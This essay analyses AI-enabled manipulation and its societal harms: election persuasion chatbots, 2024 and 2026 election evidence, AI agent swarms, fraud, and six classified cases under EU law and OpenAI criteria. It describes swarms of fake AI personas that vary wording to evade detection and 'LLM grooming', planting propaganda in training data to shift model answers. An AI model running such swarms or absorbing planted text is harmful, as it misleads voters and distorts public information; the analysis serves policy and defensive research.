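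The consultancy imagined earlier, whose chatbot posed as a neighbour to two million undecided voters, would hold long conversations like Lin's but hide their purpose, as in the test by Velez and colleagues. If 40 percent of the effect lasted and nobody countered the campaign, a net 2.5 percent of those voters would initially have to switch to overturn a lead of 40,000 votes. That is more than the American estimate of 1.3 percent and less than the Canadian and Polish ones, so the scenario is possible but far from certain.

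### Which inputs decide the outcome

The large campaign in the worked example moves the margin 25 times as far as the small one. Reaching more voters accounts for a factor of five, a higher switching rate and the absence of opponents for a factor of two each, and better persistence for a factor of 1.25. The evidence also suggests that reach matters most. Switching ranges from about 1 to 5 percent among attentive participants, and the share that lasts ranges from about 14 percent after many months to around 40 percent after one month, while reach could range from a few thousand people to half the electorate.

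Control of a popular chatbot therefore matters more than skill at persuasion, because the provider already has an audience, while a campaign has to find its listeners one at a time. Suppose that half the voters use one chatbot and that it shifts support for a ballot proposal by 1 point among all its users, as in the central estimate by Velez and colleagues. The margin would move by 1 point, or 100,000 votes in 10 million. The true effect could also be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But their experiment, with 2,566 people, couldn't reliably detect a 1-point shift, and a shift of that size could decide a close election.

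How much opposing sides cancel out each other's influence is at least as important, and none of these experiments measured it. If two parties run equally good chatbots and reach similar voters, most of the effect on the vote margin should disappear. Less will disappear if only one side has the best system, or if a provider's model leans one way in millions of private conversations that opponents can't read. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that put the same questions to a chatbot over time, since even hidden persuasion has to appear in its answers. Opponents could then respond to what the audits find.

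Rival campaigns' effects on the vote can cancel out even when both spread false claims. Suppose each of two campaigns held a million conversations using the most persuasive settings from the *Science* experiments, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. Voters would receive some 13 million false claims, yet the margin might not move. The formula would then put the harm at zero, although the public would be worse informed than before.

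A small effect on individuals can matter to a whole society by changing an election result if it reaches a large part of the electorate, pushes in one direction without an effective reply, and exceeds the gap between the candidates. A shift of 0.08 points would not change the result of most national elections, but it would have been enough in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes out of nearly six million decided the American presidency.

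## Checking for damage to elections, trust and public information

If AI manipulation had shifted the 537 votes that decided Florida, the count wouldn't have revealed it, because a count doesn't show how people would have voted otherwise. Polls can't reliably detect such small shifts either. When two candidates are about level, the margin of error for a change in the lead between two random polls of n people each is 1.96 × √(2 ÷ n). To detect a one-point change, a pollster would need to survey about 77,000 voters before the campaign and another 77,000 after it. To detect the 0.08-point shift caused by the small campaign in the worked example, each poll would need about 12 million people, more than the 10 million who voted. Even perfect polls wouldn't show whether AI, the economy or a scandal had caused the change.

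Evidence about whole populations can therefore rule out large effects much better than small ones, so a study that finds no damage may have missed damage too small for it to detect.

### Reviews of the 2024 elections

Manipulation would do systemic damage to an election if it changed the winner, or if it left much of the country unwilling to accept a correct count. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk in the world. Reviews of that year's elections found little to support this. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the large effects predicted did not happen, and that older sources of influence mattered more.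 In the United States, two major false stories in the final weeks were about people eating pets and the government's response to two hurricanes. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that Bruce Schneier of Harvard said AI had driven neither.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined each example of AI-made political content that WIRED had collected from the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which crude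 fakes made without AI, such as slowed-down speech, were seven times as common as AI content in the US campaign.

This is good evidence that AI did not flood the 2024 elections with lies that only AI could have made. It is weaker evidence about harm, because Kapoor and Narayanan counted fakes, not viewers or votes, and one fake that ten million people watch can do more harm than seventy that hardly anyone sees. They acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases, and a fake that fooled everybody would not be in it. Their cost comparison is also strongest for a single fake. At $300 each, ten thousand videos tailored to ten thousand towns would cost $3 million without AI.

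### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns used far more AI. By 4 September, researchers had identified at least 164 ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). By mid-October, their count had reached 220 ads and $137 million in spending (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). The final figure was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 then (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

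Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 percent of the AI ads, and the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) both state their conclusions in their headlines.

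The results alone can't prove that verdict, since the ads might have turned a six-point defeat into a five-point one. The polls can't prove it either. Democrats did better than the polls had predicted, so the error is no evidence of a boost for the party that ran most of the AI ads. The safer conclusion is that any effect the AI ads had was too small to overcome ordinary political forces. Many of the ads may not have been manipulation, because an AI-drawn picture of an opponent can be as obviously artificial as a cartoon. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious or promotional, to limit legal risk and damage to their reputations.

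The midterms also tested whether the losing side would accept the count. Open Measures' *After the Vote* tracked the rumours on social media. On election day, thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and faulty machines, and suggested that these were deliberate attempts to stop Republicans from voting. As the results came in, many of the same accounts called the totals statistically implausible. The rumours faded after President Trump told The New York Times that he was willing to accept the results, and they never led to disruption offline. Trump later shared posts that cast doubt on the voting machines, but by 24 November these had gained little wider attention.

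The election system held up, partly because the leader of the losing party at first accepted defeat. The rumours also relied little on AI. They mostly presented real power cuts and vote totals as sinister, and one politician's remark seems to have affected them more than any known AI campaign did.

Only 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). If a single provider had slanted all of those conversations, and each had been as persuasive as those in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the vote formula gives a shift of about 0.2 points, assuming none of the effect faded and nobody countered it. The actual shift was probably far smaller, since people mostly ask chatbots for political facts and much less often for advice on whom to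 vote for.

Kevin Greene of Princeton found that most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If a wrong answer causes one person to lose their vote, the harm is individual. But errors that mainly affect Spanish speakers could unintentionally sway a close result. Accuracy rates don't show how many people, if any, missed the vote because of a wrong answer.

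Researchers would also have trouble finding a covert campaign. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* says that researchers have lost access to large-scale data on what people see on social media, and that the platforms' archives of political ads have gaps. When a team at New York University invited the public to submit examples of AI in campaigns, very few political consultants responded, possibly because they didn't want to admit using AI. The counts of AI ads are therefore minimums, and they exclude anything that spreads without paid advertising.

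### The argument that fears are overblown

The main explanation for these modest findings predates most of them. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI were overblown because a shortage of false stories had never been what limited misinformation. Anyone who wants such stories can already find plenty for free, but most people want few of them. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small group, mainly strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, consumes most of it. Attention is also limited, so a thousand new false articles mostly compete with existing ones.

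The same reasoning applies to better and more personalized fakes. If most people never see misinformation, improving its quality won't affect them. Tailoring a message to each voter doesn't lower the cost of reaching them, which has always been the main expense. Kapoor and Narayanan add that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with its message, so it rarely changes anyone's mind.

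Simon and colleagues also argue that AI can improve reliable news, which people see far more often than misinformation. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content before misinformation gained overall. Suppose someone reads 95 accurate articles and 5 false ones in a month. If AI makes the accurate ones 1 percent more convincing, the false ones must become 19 percent more convincing to cancel out the gain. However, this treats all articles as equally important, and a single false report that the polls have closed can do more harm than many accurate articles can make up for.

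The argument fits what happened in 2024 and 2026, but it doesn't rule out every way harm could occur. In 2023 Simon and colleagues set aside chatbots that might form relationships with many people and then misinform them, because the idea was still speculative. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience, although the hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had very little effect.

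The argument about demand also concerns false stories, which people can choose to avoid. It applies less well to false impressions of what other people think, because readers who don't want misinformation can still notice that two hundred commenters seem to agree.

Simon and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with strong media, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly think their account best fits close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters.

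### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) focuses mainly on false impressions of public opinion. It defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. People often form opinions by looking at what their peers think, so a swarm could make a minority opinion look like common sense by posting it in many separate communities and having its agents approve one another's posts.

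Information manipulation by AI could damage collective judgement even if it changed each person only slightly. When a thousand people guess a quantity and their errors are independent, the error of the average guess is about 32 times smaller than a typical individual error. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, because everyone has read the same fake comments, it is only about three times smaller. The group loses most of the benefit of averaging, even if nobody's own guess gets much worse. That loss would be societal in Smuha's sense, because it falls on the group rather than on any particular member.

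Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and they include evidence that could support Simon and colleagues' view. When Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts in 2016, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that it relied on human staff, who are expensive and slow to adjust.

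In October 2026 the same lead author still described fully autonomous swarms as a future danger. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that such swarms are running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of automation: people using AI to write content, networks of fake personas that people still direct, campaigns in which agents adapt with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own goals. The IntelEye accounts probably belong at the second level, or at the third if the agents learned from reactions to their posts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of humans and AI to be the more immediate risk, because people supply local knowledge and credible accounts.

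Some parts of a swarm already exist. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), researchers have documented networks of fake accounts that run on language models. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

| Mechanism | Observed so far | Not yet shown |
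|---|---|---|
| AI accounts that pass as people | Yes, in real campaigns | How many readers they influence |
| Coordination without direct human control | Yes, among AI agents that researchers studied | Use at scale in a real campaign |
| Tactics that adapt to reactions | The technical components exist | A campaign that runs this way at scale |
| False consensus that changes opinions | Only a risk that researchers describe | An effect on a real population |
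| Planted text that AI models absorb | Attempts, and state media in training data | How often it changes the answers users get |

Failing to find a swarm is weak evidence that none exists. Investigators usually find fake accounts by noticing that the accounts behave too much alike, but a swarm would vary its wording and timing. *TeleTwin* cites a test in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate on a simulated network run on language models. Still, a hidden swarm that changed few minds would not have done systemic damage.

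Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider countries where the argument about demand and reach may fit badly. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide, and radio remains the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed by Afrobarometer. A swarm would reach few people directly, but those few include many journalists, civil servants and politicians, who might mistake a false consensus online for national opinion and repeat it on the radio. Counting only the people who see the fake posts would then understate the harm. This is a forecast based on conditions in Mali and Ethiopia. AI models are also weaker in many African languages, which hinders both attackers and the people trying to catch them.

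### What AI adds to public information

Public information would suffer systemic damage if people who looked for a reliable answer could no longer find one with reasonable effort. The share of online text that AI has written seems an obvious thing to measure, but any estimate depends on software that tries to recognise such text. The software makes mistakes in both directions, and researchers have to correct for them:

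true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 26 percent of posts as AI-written. The true share of AI posts is 20 percent if the detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of human posts, but only about 3 percent if it catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 25 percent. A researcher who doesn't know the error rates can't tell which share is correct. *TeleTwin* describes such detectors as having limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages, and much political argument takes place in such posts.

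Even an exact figure for AI's share of online content would be a poor measure of harm. It would count an accurate weather report that AI translated, but not a lie that a person typed. It would also give a page nobody visits the same weight as the front page of a newspaper.

A more direct threat is publishing text mainly so that AI models will repeat it, which researchers call LLM grooming. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so they are probably aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models.

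For planted text to damage public information, it has to get into a model's training data or search results and then change the answers people receive. There is some evidence for both steps. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite work by Waight and others, who found media coordinated by the Chinese state in training data. When they trained openly available models on more of it, the models became more favourable towards Chinese leaders and institutions. The experiment shows that planted text can change a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted the chatbots that most people use.

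Propagandists can also get their text into real newspapers. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven invented reporters, and some legitimate outlets published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A chatbot would probably reject such a story less often than one from an obscure Pravda site, because a genuine newspaper published it.

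Chatbots also seem to resist some falsehoods. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice tested popular chatbots on false claims about US elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and the chatbots consistently disputed them. But journalists and courts have rebutted these claims many times, so a model has plenty of accurate text to draw on. A planted story about a local mining dispute in Mali might have no published rebuttal, so this reassuring result may not extend to obscure falsehoods.

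In the same tests, most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including material they had generated themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real may therefore get a confident but unreliable answer.

### Trust in news and recordings

Trust would suffer systemic damage if people began to reject accurate reports and genuine recordings along with the false ones. In a March 2026 Marist University survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85 percent of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts said voters might start to doubt what is real. After the vote, others told CNA that the real harm may have been deeper division and lost trust. Someone described the 2024 elections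 to NPR (2024) as "a general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people started to give up. At a conference that Bode and Groome report on, the political scientist Lia Merivaki called AI's threat to election administration systemic.

These expectations and expert opinions can't replace a measurement of trust. A good study would show real and fake recordings to a fresh sample of people every year and record how many of each they believed. People might believe 80 percent of the real recordings and 40 percent of the fakes in the first year, then 60 percent and 20 percent four years later. A study that tested only fakes would show an improvement, because people would believe half as many of them. But people would also reject twice as many real recordings, which is the damage we would expect if Rini's argument about the epistemic backstop is right.

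General surveys of trust in the media are a much cruder measure. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a sharp decline in trust in the media, science and government, and they attribute the poor state of public debate to decades of technological disruption and democratic backsliding. A further decline in 2027 could have many causes besides AI. Warnings about misinformation might be one of them, since Simon and colleagues cite research suggesting that such alarm can reduce trust in accurate news.

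The experiments on the liar's dividend found no significant loss of trust in the media, but they were too brief to settle the question. The lack of a proven effect here mostly reflects weak methods, so it would be equally wrong to report that trust in recordings has collapsed or that it is intact.

### Fraud and the institutions that deal with it

The argument that demand limits misinformation doesn't apply to fraud, because nobody goes looking for a scam. A gang is limited by how many calls its members can make and how convincing they sound, and AI can improve both. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this difference. They excluded four scams that used deepfakes of politicians from their analysis of political misinformation, noting that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. They also described the harm from scams as individual and financial, not as a threat to democracy.

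AI's effect should therefore be easier to see in fraud than in politics. Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is are limited. The Gallup survey that Arshad cites allows a rough estimate. If 12 percent of the 15 million American victims in 2025 encountered a scam involving AI, that is 1.8 million people. If they lost as much on average as other victims, their losses came to about $8 billion of the $68 billion total.

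Both assumptions could easily be wrong. Criminals may save their best fakes for the richest targets, and a victim who never suspects a cloned voice can't report one, so official totals that rely on complaints miss these cases too. The loss that AI added is also smaller than the $8 billion total for scams that used it, because some of the callers would have tried the same trick without AI and still succeeded, though less often.

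Even a precise total would measure only collective harm. Evidence of systemic damage has to come from the institutions. Suppose a bank responds to voice cloning by holding every first payment to a new recipient for a day. The delay also harms customers whom no scammer ever called, and repaying the scam victims wouldn't give those customers their time back.

A one-day delay may still be worthwhile if it stops enough fraud, and a bank that adapts this way hasn't failed. The damage would be systemic if customers stopped using bank transfers or answering calls from their bank, or if courts had to reject genuine recordings because nobody could afford to authenticate them. To detect that, researchers would need records of delayed payments, unanswered calls and rejected evidence from before and after voice cloning became common, ideally from places where scammers adopted it at different times.

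The responses that Kapoor and Narayanan describe look more like ordinary enforcement. The US communications regulator fined the man behind a robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice $6 million, and rules against such calls had existed for years. Online platforms have long removed networks of scammers. These examples show that institutions can act on the cases they notice, but not whether guarding against the rest is becoming more burdensome. The evidence so far supports treating AI-assisted fraud as a large collective harm, but it doesn't settle whether that harm has begun to affect how banks and courts work.

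## Six cases classified step by step

The six cases range from a single phone call to tens of thousands of images. Most took place outside the European Union, so their classification under EU law assumes that the same conduct happened there. OpenAI wrote its five criteria to choose which capabilities to track, and they don't bind other companies. They are still useful for judging whether an event of this kind could lead to the level of harm that a developer prepares for.

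### The kidnapping call in Martinez

The call that cost Deborah Del Mastro $5,400 is the easiest case to classify. The harm never spread beyond one family, and repayment would remove nearly all of it, so it is an individual harm by the four criteria.

The other tests give the same result. The call falls outside the Digital Services Act (DSA) because no platform spread it, and outside the Code of Practice's definition of harmful manipulation because it targeted one private person. It also fails OpenAI's criteria on severity. At $5,400 a call, it would take about 37 million such calls to reach $200 billion, roughly the minimum for "hundreds of billions", and those losses would still be private.

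Ordinary police work follows, along with an attempt to recall the wire transfers. For the next family, the best protection is a secret word, which is also easy to set up. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), advises families to agree on one. A caller using a cloned voice doesn't know the word, however convincingly the voice cries.

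### The Montreal call centres

In March 2025, federal prosecutors in Vermont charged 25 Canadians over a scheme that had allegedly taken more than $21 million from older people in over 40 American states. According to the charges, callers in and around Montreal posed as a grandchild who was under arrest after a car crash and needed bail money, while others posed as the grandchild's lawyer. The scheme allegedly ran from 2021 until June 2024.

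Prosecutors describe callers speaking in their own voices, without cloning. To treat this as an AI case, we have to assume a similar network that gives each caller a clone of the right grandchild's voice. That would probably make the calls more successful, but the alleged total shows how much a well-organised gang can take without voice cloning.

The network hurt far more people than the Martinez caller did, but the results on the four criteria are nearly the same. Repaying the victims would remedy most of the harm. The $21 million, spread over three years, is about $7 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of estimated American scam losses for 2025. Some grandparents may now hang up on real grandchildren in trouble, which repayment wouldn't fix, but nothing in the charges shows that this has become common, so the harm counts as collective.

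The DSA doesn't cover phone calls, but if the same network found its victims through adverts on a very large platform, the platform would have to assess the adverts as illegal content. Under the Code, a gang whose staff ring each target separately probably doesn't target a "large population". A single AI system that chose the targets, cloned the grandchildren and made all the calls would fit that description much better. The network doesn't meet OpenAI's severity criterion, since it would take about 9,500 networks of this size to reach $200 billion.

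The remedies are prosecution and restitution, as in the Martinez case, but because this crime is organised, the police can stop many calls at once by closing one call centre. A conviction can also let a court order repayment to victims who never reported the crime to their local police. Banks can help by asking an 84-year-old customer why she wants $9,000 in cash that afternoon.

### The false Marco Rubio

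In mid-June 2025, someone set up an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The impostor left voice and text messages for at least five people: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025), the sender probably aimed to manipulate the recipients with AI-generated messages. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) reports that an official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

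The messages resemble those in a longer campaign. IC3 reports that impostors have posed as senior American officials since at least 2023. The impostors ask about trade and security negotiations, or request passport copies, wire transfers and introductions. Some ask for an authentication code that lets them copy the victim's contact list.

This case has five known recipients, so it fails the test of scale if only recipients are counted. Under the second criterion, however, the harm looks systemic. A minister who revealed a negotiating position to a stranger might lose nothing personally, while the minister's country could get a worse treaty. The harm also looks systemic under the third criterion, because compensating the minister would not help the country and nobody could make the stranger forget the secret.

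The damage could spread through the contact lists. An impostor who gets one official's list knows whom to approach next and which names those people trust. Lee mentions a possible example from earlier in 2025, when someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, contacted prominent people and seemed to have the contacts from Wiles's phone. This is closer to a chain of bank failures than most manipulation is, because an investigator could check each link.

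If we take diplomatic communication as the system, it would fail when ministers could no longer rely on calls from one another. The known effects are smaller: the State Department had to warn all its embassies and consulates, and officials now have more reason to check who is calling. So the messages put a shared interest at risk, but the public evidence doesn't show systemic damage.

The DSA doesn't apply, because its duties on systemic risk concern services that spread content to the public, and these were private messages. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fits far better, because foreign ministers are plainly high-stakes decision-makers and the impostor tried to deceive them as part of a plan. It doesn't matter that the attempt failed, because under the Code, signatories are to consider "near misses" as well as serious incidents, involving their own models or similar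 ones, when they identify systemic risks.

The Code, however, binds only providers of the most capable models. If the impostor used a small voice-cloning tool, the tool's maker has no duty under the Code, even though the conduct matches the definition. A signatory would have to assess what its own model adds, such as the ability to keep up a plausible conversation about tariffs after the first voicemail.

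Under OpenAI's criteria, one can imagine a path to severe harm, such as a fake warning during a military crisis. But this attempt was not net new, because a good impressionist could have left five voicemails in 2021. An AI system that held expert conversations with 500 officials at once might count as net new. It would still need a credible scenario in which thousands of people died despite the checks officials make before they act.

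The immediate remedy is to verify the message. IC3 advises recipients to find the official's number independently and call back, and to report the message to security staff or the FBI. This works well for a minister who has office staff. Providers that have signed the Code should include this case in the scenarios they test, and they would learn more from a test with a few trained officials than from another survey of thousands of ordinary voters.

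### The IntelEye accounts

The New York Times found that IntelEye's roughly 1,000 fake accounts took both sides before the Israeli elections. The company says this was defensive research.

The classification of this case depends almost entirely on how many different people read the comments, and nobody has published that number. Suppose each account posted 20 comments a day and each comment had 30 readers, for a total of 600,000 readings a day. If those readings came from 600,000 people, the accounts reached nearly a tenth of Israel's voters. If they came from 20,000 heavy users who each saw 30 comments, the accounts reached about 0.3 percent. Reaching nearly a tenth of voters could meet the criterion of scale, but reaching 0.3 percent almost certainly would not.

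If the accounts had an effect, the other three criteria favour classifying the harm as systemic. A distorted election debate affects voters who never saw the comments, an election result is hard to undo, and a platform's ranking can show a comment to far more people than its author could reach. Because the accounts posted on both sides, their effects on the vote might largely cancel out, but readers would still get a false idea of how many people were arguing and how angrily. The case is best classified as a plausible systemic risk with no demonstrated systemic harm.

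The DSA would cover similar accounts on a very large platform before a European election. The Code's definition refers to "strategic" distortion, so it fits if the purpose was to distort what voters believed, which IntelEye disputes. However, a provider assessing its own model doesn't have to settle what IntelEye intended, only whether a customer could use the model in this way for that purpose. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data can't yet fully assess, so uncertainty about IntelEye's reach is no reason to leave such campaigns out.

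OpenAI's criteria exclude this case because it is not severe enough, the same reason they exclude the imaginary consultancy with two million conversations. Paid commenters did similar work long before language models, but the accounts might still count as net new if one company could not have afforded a thousand human commenters. Checking that would require IntelEye's budget.

Platforms can remove the accounts, and a model provider can close the account behind them, without deciding whether the campaign is systemic. The duty to give researchers access to data is more useful for classification. Researchers could replace the two guesses above with measurements if they had a list of unique viewers and a record of how the platform ranked the comments.

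### Wrong answers about voting in the midterms

Before the November 2026 midterms, the American non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services. Researchers asked the services questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, covering 63 close races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample contained wrong or outdated information. A smaller share, 5.9 percent, could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

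By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained a false or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

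Other tests have found quite different error rates. Kevin Greene of Princeton found accuracy of about 92 to 95 percent on most questions of this kind, while *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. Part of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as errors. An answer that gives the right polling day but omits the identification rules is incomplete but not false.

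The share of voters who received a wrong answer depends on which service they used, so none of these rates measures it directly. If nine voters in ten asked ChatGPT and one asked Claude, about 12 percent of them would get a wrong or outdated answer. If half asked each, about 22 percent would.

A rough calculation shows how the harm might divide between individual voters and the election result. Take a state with 10 million adults, of whom 8 percent use a chatbot for election information, as in the Pew survey. Suppose a quarter of those users ask how to vote. That makes 200,000 people, and 5.9 percent of them, or 11,800, get an answer that could mislead them. If one in ten acts on it without checking and fails to vote, 1,180 people lose their vote. If those people would have split 55 to 45 between two candidates, the margin moves by only 118 votes. If the errors fell mainly on a group that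 splits 70 to 30, it would move by 472. Apart from the 8 and 5.9 percent, these inputs are guesses.

Each of the 1,180 people suffers an individual harm, and together they suffer a collective one. The harm would be societal only if the lost votes changed the result, or if people more generally gave up on finding reliable information. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) raised the second possibility, arguing that hundreds of small mistakes could wear away the truth and frustrate voters until they gave up. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, also says the answers could affect voter confidence. Both concerns are reasonable, but counting wrong answers doesn't test either.

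Hacker and colleagues draw a similar line. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, and they think even a harm this serious may not be systemic if it remains exceptional. In their view, false answers become systemic when they pollute public information at scale. By that standard, the midterm errors are a warning sign, and the calculation suggests that they did little damage to the count unless a race was extremely close.

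The DSA treats the same errors more strictly. Hacker and colleagues place false information about voting procedures under the DSA's category for elections, provided the chatbot is part of a very large service. ChatGPT's search function will have to meet the DSA's duties for such services from January 2027, so a wrong registration deadline for a Dutch election would belong in its risk assessment. According to Gardner, 32 percent of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. In Europe, a gap like this between language groups might also affect the right to non-discrimination, even when the chatbot refuses to answer and so misleads nobody.

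The Code's definition of harmful manipulation excludes the case because no one planned the errors. A provider could still add false content to its own list of systemic risks, and the Code lists a tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of them. This route is narrow because, as Hacker and colleagues note, error rates tend to fall as models improve, which makes it hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced ones. In one comparison they cite, GPT-3.5 made things up 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 29 percent. But they add that a better model may state its remaining errors more convincingly and back them with plausible but misleading sources.

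The case of chatbots giving wrong voting answers does fairly well on two of OpenAI's criteria, because the error rate is easy to measure and a voter who misses an election can't vote in it later. It fails on severity. It is also probably not net new, since a search engine in 2021 could send a voter to a page with last year's deadline.

The remedy lies mostly with the companies. They can show the election office's page instead of a paraphrase, retest the answers whenever a state changes its rules, and correct errors while people still have time to vote. A compensation claim would help little because the voter would have to prove what the chatbot wrote and that they would otherwise have voted.

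### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could have its chatbot Grok turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised image. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were generated and shared on the platform.

The pictures show real people in situations that never occurred, and viewers who see a copy elsewhere may think it is real. Anyone who saw the user's request above the picture knew it was fake, so this isn't an obvious case of information manipulation. But the MIT repository puts sexual imagery in the same subdomain as fraud and targeted manipulation, so people who classify AI harms will find such cases under this heading.

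The harm to the people shown is individual and severe, whether or not any viewer believed the image. A court can award them money, and a platform can delete the original post, but copies may circulate for decades, so the harm meets the irreversibility criterion. The scale is also large, although 23,000 is the number of images rather than children, and some children may appear in many of them.

The criterion about harm beyond the individual total needs more care. If women and parents stop posting ordinary photographs because any stranger could do this to them, people Grok never depicted have also lost something. In a related point, Hacker and colleagues count floods of gendered sexual images among the ways platforms discriminate at scale. We would need a survey to know how many people have withdrawn. The last criterion is the clearest, because the model produced the images inside the service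 that distributed them, so one user's request could become a public example for the next. Together, the criteria support the systemic label better here than in any of the other five cases.

Under the DSA, the images fall into three of the four categories: illegal content, fundamental rights, and the category that includes gender-based violence and the protection of minors. As a very large platform, X had to assess these risks. It also had to do so before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on them, and a tool that edits photographs of strangers on request surely qualifies. Vergnolle argues that this framework should have helped to prevent the scandal, and treats the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether the framework can be enforced. If regulators can't act effectively on images of child abuse, which hardly anyone defends, they will struggle far more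 with disputed political content.

The Code covers this case less directly. Grok's images weren't meant to change what a large population believed or did, so they fall outside harmful manipulation. The Code does name child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images among the examples that providers should consider when they draw up their own lists of risks. Providers should also take account of the software into which a model may foreseeably be integrated, which for Grok means X. But, again, much weaker image models can produce such pictures, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced models.

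Of the six cases, this one also comes closest to passing OpenAI's criteria. The harm is immediate, and no feasible remedy undoes it. Software for undressing people in photographs already existed, but a free version inside a huge social network arguably changed the cost and scale enough to count as net new. Severity depends on whether psychological injury counts as "grave injury", which OpenAI doesn't specify, and on whether thousands of people suffered it. Even if both were true, one would still have to show that frontier AI was needed.

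Several remedies apply together. The people shown can demand removal and compensation, and police can investigate the users who asked for the images. X has to reduce the risk from combining the model with the platform. The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate such images also applies. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more rules or only had to enforce existing ones. The ban at least covers small apps, which the DSA does not require to assess systemic risk.

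### Where the tests disagree

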